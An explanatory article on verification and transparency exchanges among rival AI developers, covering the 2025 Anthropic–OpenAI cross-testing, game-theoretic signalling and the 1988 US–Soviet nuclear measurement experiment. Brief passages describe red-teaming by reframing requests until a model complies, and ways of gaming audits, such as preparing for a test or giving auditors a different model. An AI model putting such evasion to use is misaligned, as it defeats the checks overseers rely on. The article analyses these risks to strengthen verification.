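# Technical verification and transparency exchanges among AI developers without binding limits

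## What a technical exchange without binding limits is

In early summer 2025, two competing AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) presented Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day. Neither company had promised to change anything in response to the results.

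In a technical exchange, parties share measurements, access, methods or warnings so that others can judge what they say about their technology. The exchange has no binding limits when no party takes on an enforceable duty to stop, cap or postpone what it is building. States worked this way with nuclear weapons long before anyone did so with AI. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, which *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites as a precedent for AI. The parties can be governments, companies or a mixture. They are usually rivals, so they put little trust in each other's unsupported assurances.

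### Verification, transparency and limits

Verification means checking a party's claim against evidence that does not rest on that party's word alone. Writers on treaties often use the word more narrowly, for checking whether a party has kept a rule, which would leave nothing to verify where nobody had agreed to one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses this narrower meaning and describes a "prover" trying to show a "verifier" that it is complying. The prover may be a company or a government, and its proof may be false. Declarations come before the check, and enforcement may follow it. The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from computer security and are useful for any exchange, including one without binding limits.

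*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) focuses on verifiable claims rather than rules. It defines a verifiable claim as a statement that is precise enough to turn out false and whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. A company can make such a claim, for example that it tested a model for a certain danger before release, without taking on any obligation. The paper distinguishes this kind of verification from formal verification in computer science, which seeks mathematical proof. Verification in the paper's sense establishes how likely a claim is to be true, and the likelihood it can reach varies with the claim.

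Transparency means making information available to others, whether or not they can check it. Many developers release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's intended uses, limitations and test results. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that outsiders often cannot reproduce what a system card reports, because it may describe an earlier version of the model that they cannot access. The problem is worse between military rivals, because a state may have reasons to exaggerate or understate its models' abilities. Verification is also possible with hardly any transparency, as when an inspector confirms a single fact and keeps everything else confidential.

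A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers rivals' uncertainty about one another's actions or intentions. The term became popular during the Cold War. Shoker and her co-authors give as examples direct telephone lines for nuclear crises, invitations to watch military exercises that might otherwise look like preparations for attack, and rules for how hostile navies behave when their ships meet. Some confidence-building measures are part of treaties. The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, for example, required its members to exchange data on troop movements. Most technical exchanges are confidence-building measures, but the term also covers many steps that require no measurement or testing.

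A binding limit is an enforceable obligation not to build, train or deploy something. Brundage and colleagues note that no outside authority can force a state to keep an arms control agreement. States rely mostly on reciprocity, meaning a state that cheats can expect others to develop the same weapon. An arms control agreement is still a binding limit, because it creates a duty not to have something and gives the other members grounds to respond to a breach.

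### A limit, an access contract and a pledge

The word "binding" can be confusing here, because a contract can be legally binding without limiting either company. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on such a contract. According to a Korean account of the story, SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers had worked earlier in the year on a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses in each other's models. Each company would have accessed the other's commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model running on the developer's servers. Neither would have kept the other's data. A Taiwanese account, UDN's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, adds that the deal excluded unreleased models.

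It is unclear whether the companies ever signed. Both of those accounts place the talks earlier in the year and leave the outcome open, while *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes negotiations as still under way. The answer doesn't affect the definition, because the reported terms would have barred a company from secretly storing its rival's data but not from continuing to sell its own model after learning of a dangerous flaw in it.

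A third arrangement is the voluntary pledge, in which a party announces that it will do something but nobody can legally force it to. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies signed an accord at the White House that committed them to independent external auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, this oversight is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public hears.

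Pledges can sound like limits. Brundage and colleagues collect typical statements by AI developers, including a promise not to create or sell systems intended to cause harm. Like a limit, this promise concerns what the company may build, but it gives nobody the power to stop the company. Most cases can be sorted by asking what act would break the commitment and who could do anything about it.

### A few terms from AI

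Current AI models consist largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on enormous quantities of data and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model, and can also retrain it to remove its good behaviour. Developers who want to keep control therefore guard the weights and let outsiders use the model through an API.

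Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of the chips that do this work. It matters for verification because it is physical. Brundage and colleagues observe that people can copy data, code and models at almost no cost, whereas an inspector can count and track chips, each of which performs a finite and known number of operations per second. The quantities are also large, and few companies make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, estimates that the compute used to train the most capable models has doubled roughly every six months over a decade, and that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the group changes over time.

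A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the simplest form, in which evaluators send the model dangerous requests and see whether it refuses. In red-teaming, people try to get round the model's defences with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questioning. This catches failures that single questions miss, since a model may refuse at first but comply after the user reframes the request a few times.

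Safeguards are the defences that developers train into a model, such as refusals of certain requests, or place around it, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Readers need to know which safeguards were switched on to interpret a test result. In the 2025 exercise, both companies relaxed some of the filters, so the results describe the models rather than the products that customers use.

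### The six parts of an exchange

Safety engineers in the nuclear, aviation and defence industries use a standard method called Claims, Arguments and Evidence to make the case that a system is safe. Brundage and colleagues propose using it for AI. A claim is an assertion put forward for others to accept. Evidence, such as test results, design documents and records of how the developers worked, supports the claim. The argument connects the evidence to the claim and is often the weak point. For example, a thousand simulated conversations without a harmful answer only support the claim that a model is safe for the public if real users behave something like the simulated ones.

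When the parties are rivals, a logical case is not enough. They also have to agree on who checks it and on what terms. Every exchange therefore has six parts: what is claimed, what evidence and argument support it, who checks it, what stays secret, who learns the result, and what happens if the result is bad.

Claims vary widely in how far anyone can check them. Outsiders can check whether a company follows its own published rules on data, but can hardly check whether it acts in line with society's interests. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that outsiders can verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, how it divides that power between training and inference, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed a declared safety procedure. It also judges that outsiders cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings, and that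 often the developer cannot either. Exchanges about AI therefore deal mainly with what developers did and how models behaved in tests.

The evidence testers can gather depends on their access. Testers who use a model through an API see little besides its answers. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic had to leave out every test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning text. Deeper evidence might include training records, staff interviews or hardware readings.

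The checker may be a competitor, a government body, a private firm of experts, or the company's own auditors if the company then publishes some of their findings. Brundage and colleagues prefer outside auditors with a reputation to lose, and add that someone must pay them and someone must hold them to account. A competitor has expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but it also has a commercial interest in what it sees.

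Some information always stays secret, and the parties have to agree on what. Even the location or size of a data centre can reveal strategic information, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes as a trade-off between transparency and security. A contract can partly address this by forbidding the checker to keep data. Confidential computing can also help, by running a program in protected hardware that hides the data and can prove which program ran. A developer could supply its model and an evaluator its test questions, and each would learn only the result. The Board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every attack a state could mount.

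The two parties may keep the results to themselves, share them with a regulator or publish them. Publication gives customers and legislators something to hold a developer to, while private reporting makes it easier to admit a serious fault. An exchange can also combine the two. In 2025 the two companies showed each other their results before publishing them, to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

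An exchange without binding limits differs most from a treaty in what happens after a bad result. A breach of an arms control agreement can bring sanctions, a matching weapons programme or even military action. In an exchange, nothing follows automatically. The developer may repair the fault, delay a release or carry on, and the others may trust it less or end the arrangement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives verification three purposes: to detect breaches of an agreement, to deter them and to build confidence. Because an exchange sets no limits to breach, verification within it serves almost entirely to build confidence.

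### Parallel action and joint action

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on common goals, then act independently and in parallel. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards good uses without setting up any joint work. In collaboration, parties pursue a goal together, as the American and British AI Safety Institutes did in a joint exercise in safety research and testing. Scholars in international relations and in management use these terms in other ways.

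The distinction matters because the two kinds require very different amounts of trust. Developers that each publish their own test results in an agreed format do not need to give anyone access to their systems. In the 2025 exercise, each company ran its tests alone, but the exercise still narrowly counts as collaboration because neither could have run its tests the same way if the other had not relaxed its filters. Closer joint work leaves each side more exposed. For example, Bucknall and co-authors mention the possibility that one side hides a backdoor, a secret means of entry, in infrastructure that both sides built.

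### From verifiable claims to confidence-building measures, 2020–2023

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* has 59 authors, from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google and Intel, and grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles. The paper objects that such principles are not binding and are often too vague to test, so a responsible developer has no way to show that it is responsible. It also warns that competition can weaken safety, because a company that cannot tell whether its rivals are neglecting safety has a reason to do the same.

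"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) made ten recommendations. Four concern institutions: a task force to work out how to organise and fund third-party audits, red-team exercises with shared methods, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and more sharing of information about AI incidents. Three concern software: standards for audit trails (records of how developers built and used a system), research into interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and better tools for protecting personal data in machine learning. The last three concern hardware: security features in AI chips, very detailed measurement by at least one laboratory of a single project's computing use, and public funding for academics to test industry's claims.

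None of the ten calls for a developer to stop or cap anything. Brundage and colleagues did not think verification was enough on its own. They wrote that some important claims are hard to check, and that governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. They also warn in an appendix that cooperation between competitors can violate American antitrust law, under which courts have consistently refused to accept safety as a defence of anticompetitive conduct.

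Three years later, the concern had moved from public trust in companies to mistrust between states. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings in August 2023. The participants worried that large general-purpose models might cause accidents or lead one military to misread another. They proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, marks showing the origin of AI-generated content, joint red-teaming and table-top exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations.

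Their case for voluntary measures rested on the nature of the technology. Talks on weapons treaties tend to overlook general-purpose tools that are not obviously weapons. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a rule set in advance may not address its actual capabilities. A voluntary measure can start small, and the parties can revise or abandon it. The proceedings also make the more specific argument that safety research and performance research are separate enough for rivals to share the first and withhold the second. This is only partly right, as Bucknall and colleagues show with the counterexample of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which makes models both safer and more capable.

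The participants acknowledged the weak points. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the American defence secretary, which suggests that a channel is useful only if both sides are willing to use it. Nobody at the workshop could say exactly what should count as an AI "incident", or how to make sure that reports were accurate. It was also unclear why states would join. Some participants suggested offering access to shared data to states that accept monitoring, but the United States and China already have plenty of data, and Shoker and colleagues concede that the offer may not be enough for them.

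## How an exchange can build trust when nobody is bound

Without binding limits, the parties to an exchange can act just as they would have without it, so any trust must come from what they learn about one another. This can happen in four ways. A party's willingness to open up may be evidence that it behaves well. Openness by some parties may put pressure on the others. Better information may calm rivals who compete only out of fear. The parties may also learn how to check one another before they agree on any limit.

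### Signals that a careless rival would avoid

Suppose a company wants to know whether a rival is careful or careless about safety, and thinks the two equally likely. It invites the rival to let outsiders test its newest model. For the sake of illustration, say that 90 per cent of careful companies would accept and 30 per cent of careless ones. Among 100 such rivals, 45 of the 50 careful ones would accept, and 15 of the 50 careless ones. If the rival accepts, the chance that it is careful is therefore 45 in 60. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

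(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Suppose the test is so gentle that 85 per cent of careless companies would accept it too. An acceptance then raises the belief only from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.875, or about 0.51, so the company learns almost nothing. A refusal of the demanding test would lower the belief from 0.5 to 0.125, because 35 of the 40 companies that refuse are careless. A refusal of the gentle test would lower it only to 0.4.

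Agreeing to a check is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that trustworthy companies agree more often than untrustworthy ones. Scholars of international relations use the term "costly signal" for an action that a party with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A demanding test is a better signal than an audit that only requires every company to pay the same fee. A careless company with plenty of money will pay the fee, but it has a reason to avoid the test because it expects the testers to find something.

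The costs can also fall at different times. A party can incur a cost at the outset that doesn't depend on what it does later (a sunk cost), or arrange to incur one if it breaks its word (tied hands). Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds installment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which a party incurs at the start but can partly recover later. In Quek's experiments, all four could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs did so even when it was low.

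By this standard, the 2025 exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI was a fairly weak signal. The models were already public, so even a careless company would have risked little by letting a rival test them. Letting the rival publish its findings was a bigger risk.

Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that AI developers and armed forces urgently need credible signals of benignness. Brundage, also the lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, wrote the essay before the American presidential election of November 2024. "Benign" here means not posing a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need high confidence that the developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe by accident or through poor security, and that its statements about risks and about how people use its technology are complete and accurate.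 They would also need to know that it has no plans to harm anyone, and that they would see any change of plan early enough to respond.

Building trust is urgent because competition creates pressure to neglect safety, which Brundage sees among armed forces as well as companies. The pressure eases when each side knows that its rivals are careful too. But Brundage thought that no pre-release testing in the industry had come close to giving rivals this assurance. Plans are especially hard to demonstrate, since a test of a model reveals little about what its owner will do next year. Brundage concedes that decisive proof of good intentions may require a party to restrict its own choices, in which case an exchange without binding limits can supply only part of the proof.

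### When silence looks bad

A party may disclose information it would rather keep private because staying silent would hurt it more. Economists call this argument "unravelling" and usually credit Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. Suppose ten developers have safety scores that run from 1 to 10. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Customers assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones.

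If everyone is silent, customers assume a score of 5.5, so the developers with scores of 6 to 10 gain by disclosing. The average of those still silent drops to 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 disclose. The average then drops to 2, so the developer with 3 discloses, and this continues until only the worst developer is silent. Customers then know every score, even though no one was required to disclose.

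The argument fails unless four conditions hold. Developers must be able to prove what they disclose, because otherwise one with a low score can claim a 10. Disclosure must also do them little harm. If it hurts a developer as much as losing two points would, perhaps because it gives away trade secrets, the process stops halfway and the developers with scores of 1 to 5 all stay silent. Customers must know that a silent developer has a score. If some developers have never run the test, one with a low score can hide among them, and a developer that fears the result has a reason not to run it. Finally, customers must notice the silence and care about it.

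Everyone must also agree on which results are good, and military rivals often don't. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev, who found that a state may hide its strength even if this leads to war, because an enemy who knew about it would prepare effective countermeasures.

When these conditions fail, observers who treat silence as guilt can make serious mistakes. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. According to Coe and Vaynman, senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence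 of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that fear for the regime's survival could also explain it. This misreading contributed to the 2003 war.

An AI developer that refuses access to a rival's testers may be hiding a dangerous model or a profitable training method. Developers can make refusals easier to interpret by agreeing in advance on what anyone may withhold.

### Two games

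Whether information changes behaviour also depends on why the parties are competing. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In the tables below, developers A and B each choose between taking care and cutting corners. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The payoffs come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), which uses them for states that cooperate or compete.

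| Prisoner's dilemma | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A cuts corners | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

| Assurance game | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A cuts corners | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if B takes care, and 0 instead of −1 if B doesn't. Even perfect proof that B is careful would not change A's choice.

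In the assurance game, A prefers to take care if B takes care and to cut corners if B cuts corners. Its choice depends on p, the probability it gives to B's taking care. Taking care is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average, and cutting corners is worth p, so A should take care when p is above one half. Suppose that careful rivals take care and careless ones do not. The company in the earlier example began with p at 0.5, where the two choices are worth the same. After the rival accepts the demanding test, p rises to 0.75. Taking care is then worth 1.25 and cutting corners 0.75, so the information alone has made taking care the better choice. After the gentle test, the advantage of taking care is only about 0.03.

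The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses it to explain why states that want peace may still arm. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but he may still go for the rabbit because he suspects that someone else will, or that someone else suspects him. States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. In Jervis's example, Britain needed its navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the navy could also threaten any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

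An exchange can help in ways that the tables leave out. Jervis points out that a state which can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before deciding. Early knowledge of a rival's behaviour gives a developer some of the same freedom to wait. If the same parties play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with no known end, each can reward care and punish carelessness, which makes the game more like a stag hunt. They can only punish what they can see, so information is useful here too, but only when combined with a threat of punishment.

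Nobody knows which table describes AI developers, and the answer may differ from one company to another. When there are many companies, each is also tempted to benefit from the others' caution without being cautious itself. Jervis also warns that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may not be content later. Trust based on what a rival currently wants therefore has to be renewed regularly.

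### Learning to verify before there is a limit

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the parties need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cutting corners. They can't apply a penalty without detecting the offence, so they need a way to verify compliance before a limit can work. An exchange can let them develop that verification method early, even if neither side comes to trust the other more.

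The history of nuclear arms control lends this idea some support. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest verification systems followed weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. Baker recommends that governments and companies start the same way with AI. They would develop secure, affordable methods of inspecting AI chips and set up an incomplete system whose gaps they could close quickly if political support appeared.

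Better methods can also make new agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964 partly because neither superpower could observe the other well enough, and that satellites later made the similar SALT I agreement possible. The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles also depended on a technical solution. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place, but it eventually realised that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet visitors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, American officials proposed placing a sensor at the gate of a single missile factory to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

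Most of this evidence comes from states that already had a treaty or were negotiating one, so it supports gradual development better than working with no limit planned. The Joint Verification Experiment is a closer parallel, and Brundage cites it as an inspiration for high-profile trials with AI. Those trials would start with companies. Armed forces might eventually test one another's AI systems, but Brundage thinks this would need much stronger foundations.

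### Cheap talk

The obvious objection is that joining an exchange may be cheap talk, meaning communication that a liar can imitate because it requires no sacrifice. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of one another, go further and doubt that any useful signal exists. They argue that hostile states will also cooperate when the risk is low, and that a risk high enough to deter them will scare off friendly states too.

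Kydd answered this with a model that Yoder and Haynes describe in detail. Some players are benign and have the preferences of the assurance game, while others are hostile and have those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. They play twice, and the stakes can differ between rounds. If the first-round stakes are very low, hostile players cooperate to win trust and then betray it when more is at stake. If they are too high, benign players don't dare to cooperate. At stakes in between, only benign players cooperate, because both types lose the same amount if betrayed but only hostile players give up a gain by not exploiting the other player. This middle range exists at every level of initial trust, though less trusting players have to start with smaller stakes.

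Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, at Purdue University. The players won real money, up to a dollar in the second round, and the first-round stakes ranged from a fifth to twice those of the second. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence of good intentions. Pairs of benign players went on to cooperate most often when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range, as the model implies.

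But they cooperated much less than they should have. Even when each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign, benign pairs cooperated in the second round at most 54 per cent of the time. When the chance was one third, they failed to do so 60 to 80 per cent of the time at middling stakes. Many players lost money because they were too pessimistic. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round would have earned a benign player 91 cents on average, against 65 cents for refusing. Students playing for a dollar may not behave like ministers or chief executives, and Yoder and Haynes accept that experienced policymakers might come closer to the model. Still, the results suggest that a signal will often persuade people less than it should under Bayes' rule, especially where distrust is already deep.

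Developers can answer the charge that an exchange is mere talk by choosing the stakes carefully and raising them in steps. Brundage suggests sharing information tit for tat as trust grows. The cross-testing contract that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly discussed in 2026 left out unreleased models, which made it easier for both cautious and careless companies to accept.

### False confidence

A passed test can also do harm if people believe it means more than it does. Suppose observers think there is an even chance that a model is dangerous. They believe that every safe model passes a certain test and that the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous ones. After a pass, they put the chance that the model is safe at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. Now suppose the developer has found a way to prepare for the test, so it catches only 20 per cent of dangerous models. The right figure is 0.5 / (0.5 +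 0.4), or 0.56. Observers who don't know about the preparation will still put the chance at 0.83 and may relax their precautions.

Deception of this kind has happened with simpler products. Brundage mentions the emissions scandal at Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test and cut emissions during it. An AI developer could do something similar by giving its auditors a different model from the one they are meant to audit.

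Inspectors can also be honest and thorough but look in the wrong places. Baker describes how the early system for checking that countries were not building nuclear weapons focused on the facilities they declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

The failure in Iraq led governments to strengthen the inspections considerably. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems that followed, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is encouraging, although it can't include violations that nobody detected. Evidence from outside the test also helps, and Brundage proposes international rewards for whistleblowers who report false claims, modelled on those the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud. An exchange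 can reduce the danger more simply by publishing which model the testers saw, who chose it and what the testers didn't examine.

### Transparency and security

A more fundamental objection is that openness can endanger the party that opens up. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. Monitoring must detect cheating often enough to make it unattractive, but reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or to build more weapons. The need for transparency therefore sets a minimum chance of detection, and the need for security sets a maximum. If the minimum is 70 per cent and the maximum is 60, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring reveals only whether the state is arming, the two sides can always reach an agreement, however great the temptation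 to cheat.

The minimum rises when a state could arm quickly, when cheating would give it a large advantage, or when the weapon resembles something civilian. The maximum falls when other secrets lie close to what the inspectors need to see. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit air forces, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain refused inspections. Its navy minister worried that they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

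Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied, in which the problem arose, account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They do not claim that the problem caused all of it.

AI scores badly on several of these points. It is a general-purpose technology, and inspectors would need to examine people and computers that also hold a company's most valuable secrets. An exchange without limits has an advantage over a treaty in that there is no hidden breach to catch, so partial evidence can still be useful. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, states accept some exposure because the agreement saves them the cost of an arms race. A developer that joins an exchange gets no promise of restraint from its rivals, so it will probably tolerate less exposure.

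One remedy is a neutral third party that reports only the answer to an agreed question. Brundage suggests this for AI, with auditors who confirm a claim without passing on all the evidence. Both sides must trust the third party to report what it finds and keep everything else secret. In Iraq, American intelligence penetrated the United Nations inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. An AI developer has a similar but milder worry when its evaluator also works for its competitors.

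## Joint measurement experiments between rival states

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The two governments had argued for years about the size of Soviet tests, and neither would accept figures it could not check.

The two countries had already agreed to a limit in July 1974, when they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It bans underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. One kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons. The episode is therefore evidence that an exchange can make a limit verifiable, but it doesn't show that an exchange can replace a limit.

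### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The treaty was still unratified in 1988, although both governments had said since 1976 that they would observe it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, the Senate had withheld its consent partly because of doubts that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

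To improve measurements, the treaty's protocol would require each country to give the other geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each geologically distinct testing area. But the protocol would take effect only on ratification, and the United States was refusing to ratify because it lacked the evidence this exchange would provide. Even after ratification, neither country could have independently checked the yields the other declared.

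### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. Seismologists measure how far the ground moves in a particular type of wave, correct for distance and take a logarithm to get the magnitude, m. The magnitude depends on the yield, Y, which is the explosion's energy in kilotons:

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

Scientists find a and b by plotting the magnitudes of explosions whose yields they know. The constant b is the rate at which magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield, while a depends largely on the rock beneath the test site. American analysts had many known yields from Nevada and some from French tests in the Sahara, but very few from the Soviet Union. The US government kept its own constants secret. Published research gives the following values for P waves, the fast compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior:

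| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

An analyst who applied the Nevada constants to a Soviet explosion of magnitude 6.08 would estimate its yield at about 465 kilotons, three times the true figure.

The difference comes from the temperature of the rock deep beneath each site. Nevada is geologically young and active, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so the waves are much stronger when they reach distant stations. If b is the same at both sites, an uncorrected offset of d magnitude units multiplies every yield estimate by 10^(d/b). With b at 0.75 and an offset of 0.35, the multiplier is 10^0.467, or about 2.9, so a permitted test of 150 kilotons would look like one of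 about 440 kilotons.

American analysts subtracted a correction for the offset, so the argument was over its size. Some comparisons of seismic stations in the western and eastern United States gave an offset as low as 0.1. The Office of Technology Assessment put it at 0.3 to 0.4, largely because surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock, showed a smaller difference between the two countries' tests than P waves did. The US government had already increased its correction several times in a decade on the advice of scientific panels, and each increase lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. Evernden, a geophysicist, and Marsh, a defence analyst, argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) that failing to allow properly for geology had led to false accusations of cheating.

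The yield estimates depended heavily on the offset. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues estimated the yields of the six largest tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986. With an offset of 0.35, the P waves gave an average of 153 kilotons. With an offset of 0.20, and b at 0.75, the same recordings would have given an average of about 240 kilotons.

### Errors that look like cheating

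Even with the right offset, every estimate has some random error. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its explosions will measure slightly above the limit. By some methods, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 measured above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests. A government could not exploit this error to cheat, because it could not predict the error's direction. Each further illegal test would also increase the chance that at least one looked like a clear violation.

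Seismologists describe accuracy with an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between half the estimate and twice the estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment gives these factors for large explosions, and the last column applies them to an estimate of 150 kilotons:

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Likely true yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as US officials usually described it | 2 | 75–300 |
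| Seismic, combining several types of wave | 1.5–1.6 | about 95–240 |
| Seismic, combined and calibrated at the test site | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX (a cable buried near the bomb) | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| Analysis of radioactive debris | 1.1 | 136–165 |

Debris analysis is the most accurate method, but rivals could hardly use it on each other's tests, because it requires access to the site and may reveal how the weapon works.

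Statistical studies of the whole Soviet programme found a pattern consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reported this conclusion to a Senate committee in February 1987, weeks before the administration repeated its accusation. Sceptics pointed out that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site grew much larger about two years after the signing, which might mean the Soviet Union had first tested at the limit and then gone above it. Others replied that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site.

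### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted to settle the matter with CORRTEX, a system that American scientists had developed in the mid-1970s. CORRTEX is called a hydrodynamic method because it measures the shock wave in the first few thousandths of a second after the explosion, when the rock around the bomb behaves like a fluid.

For a test near 150 kilotons, technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the expanding shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it from the bottom up. A recorder on the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their return, which shows how much of the cable is still intact. From this, analysts calculate the radius of the shock wave at each moment. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster, and for most of the rocks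 at American test sites its motion roughly follows a formula from Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

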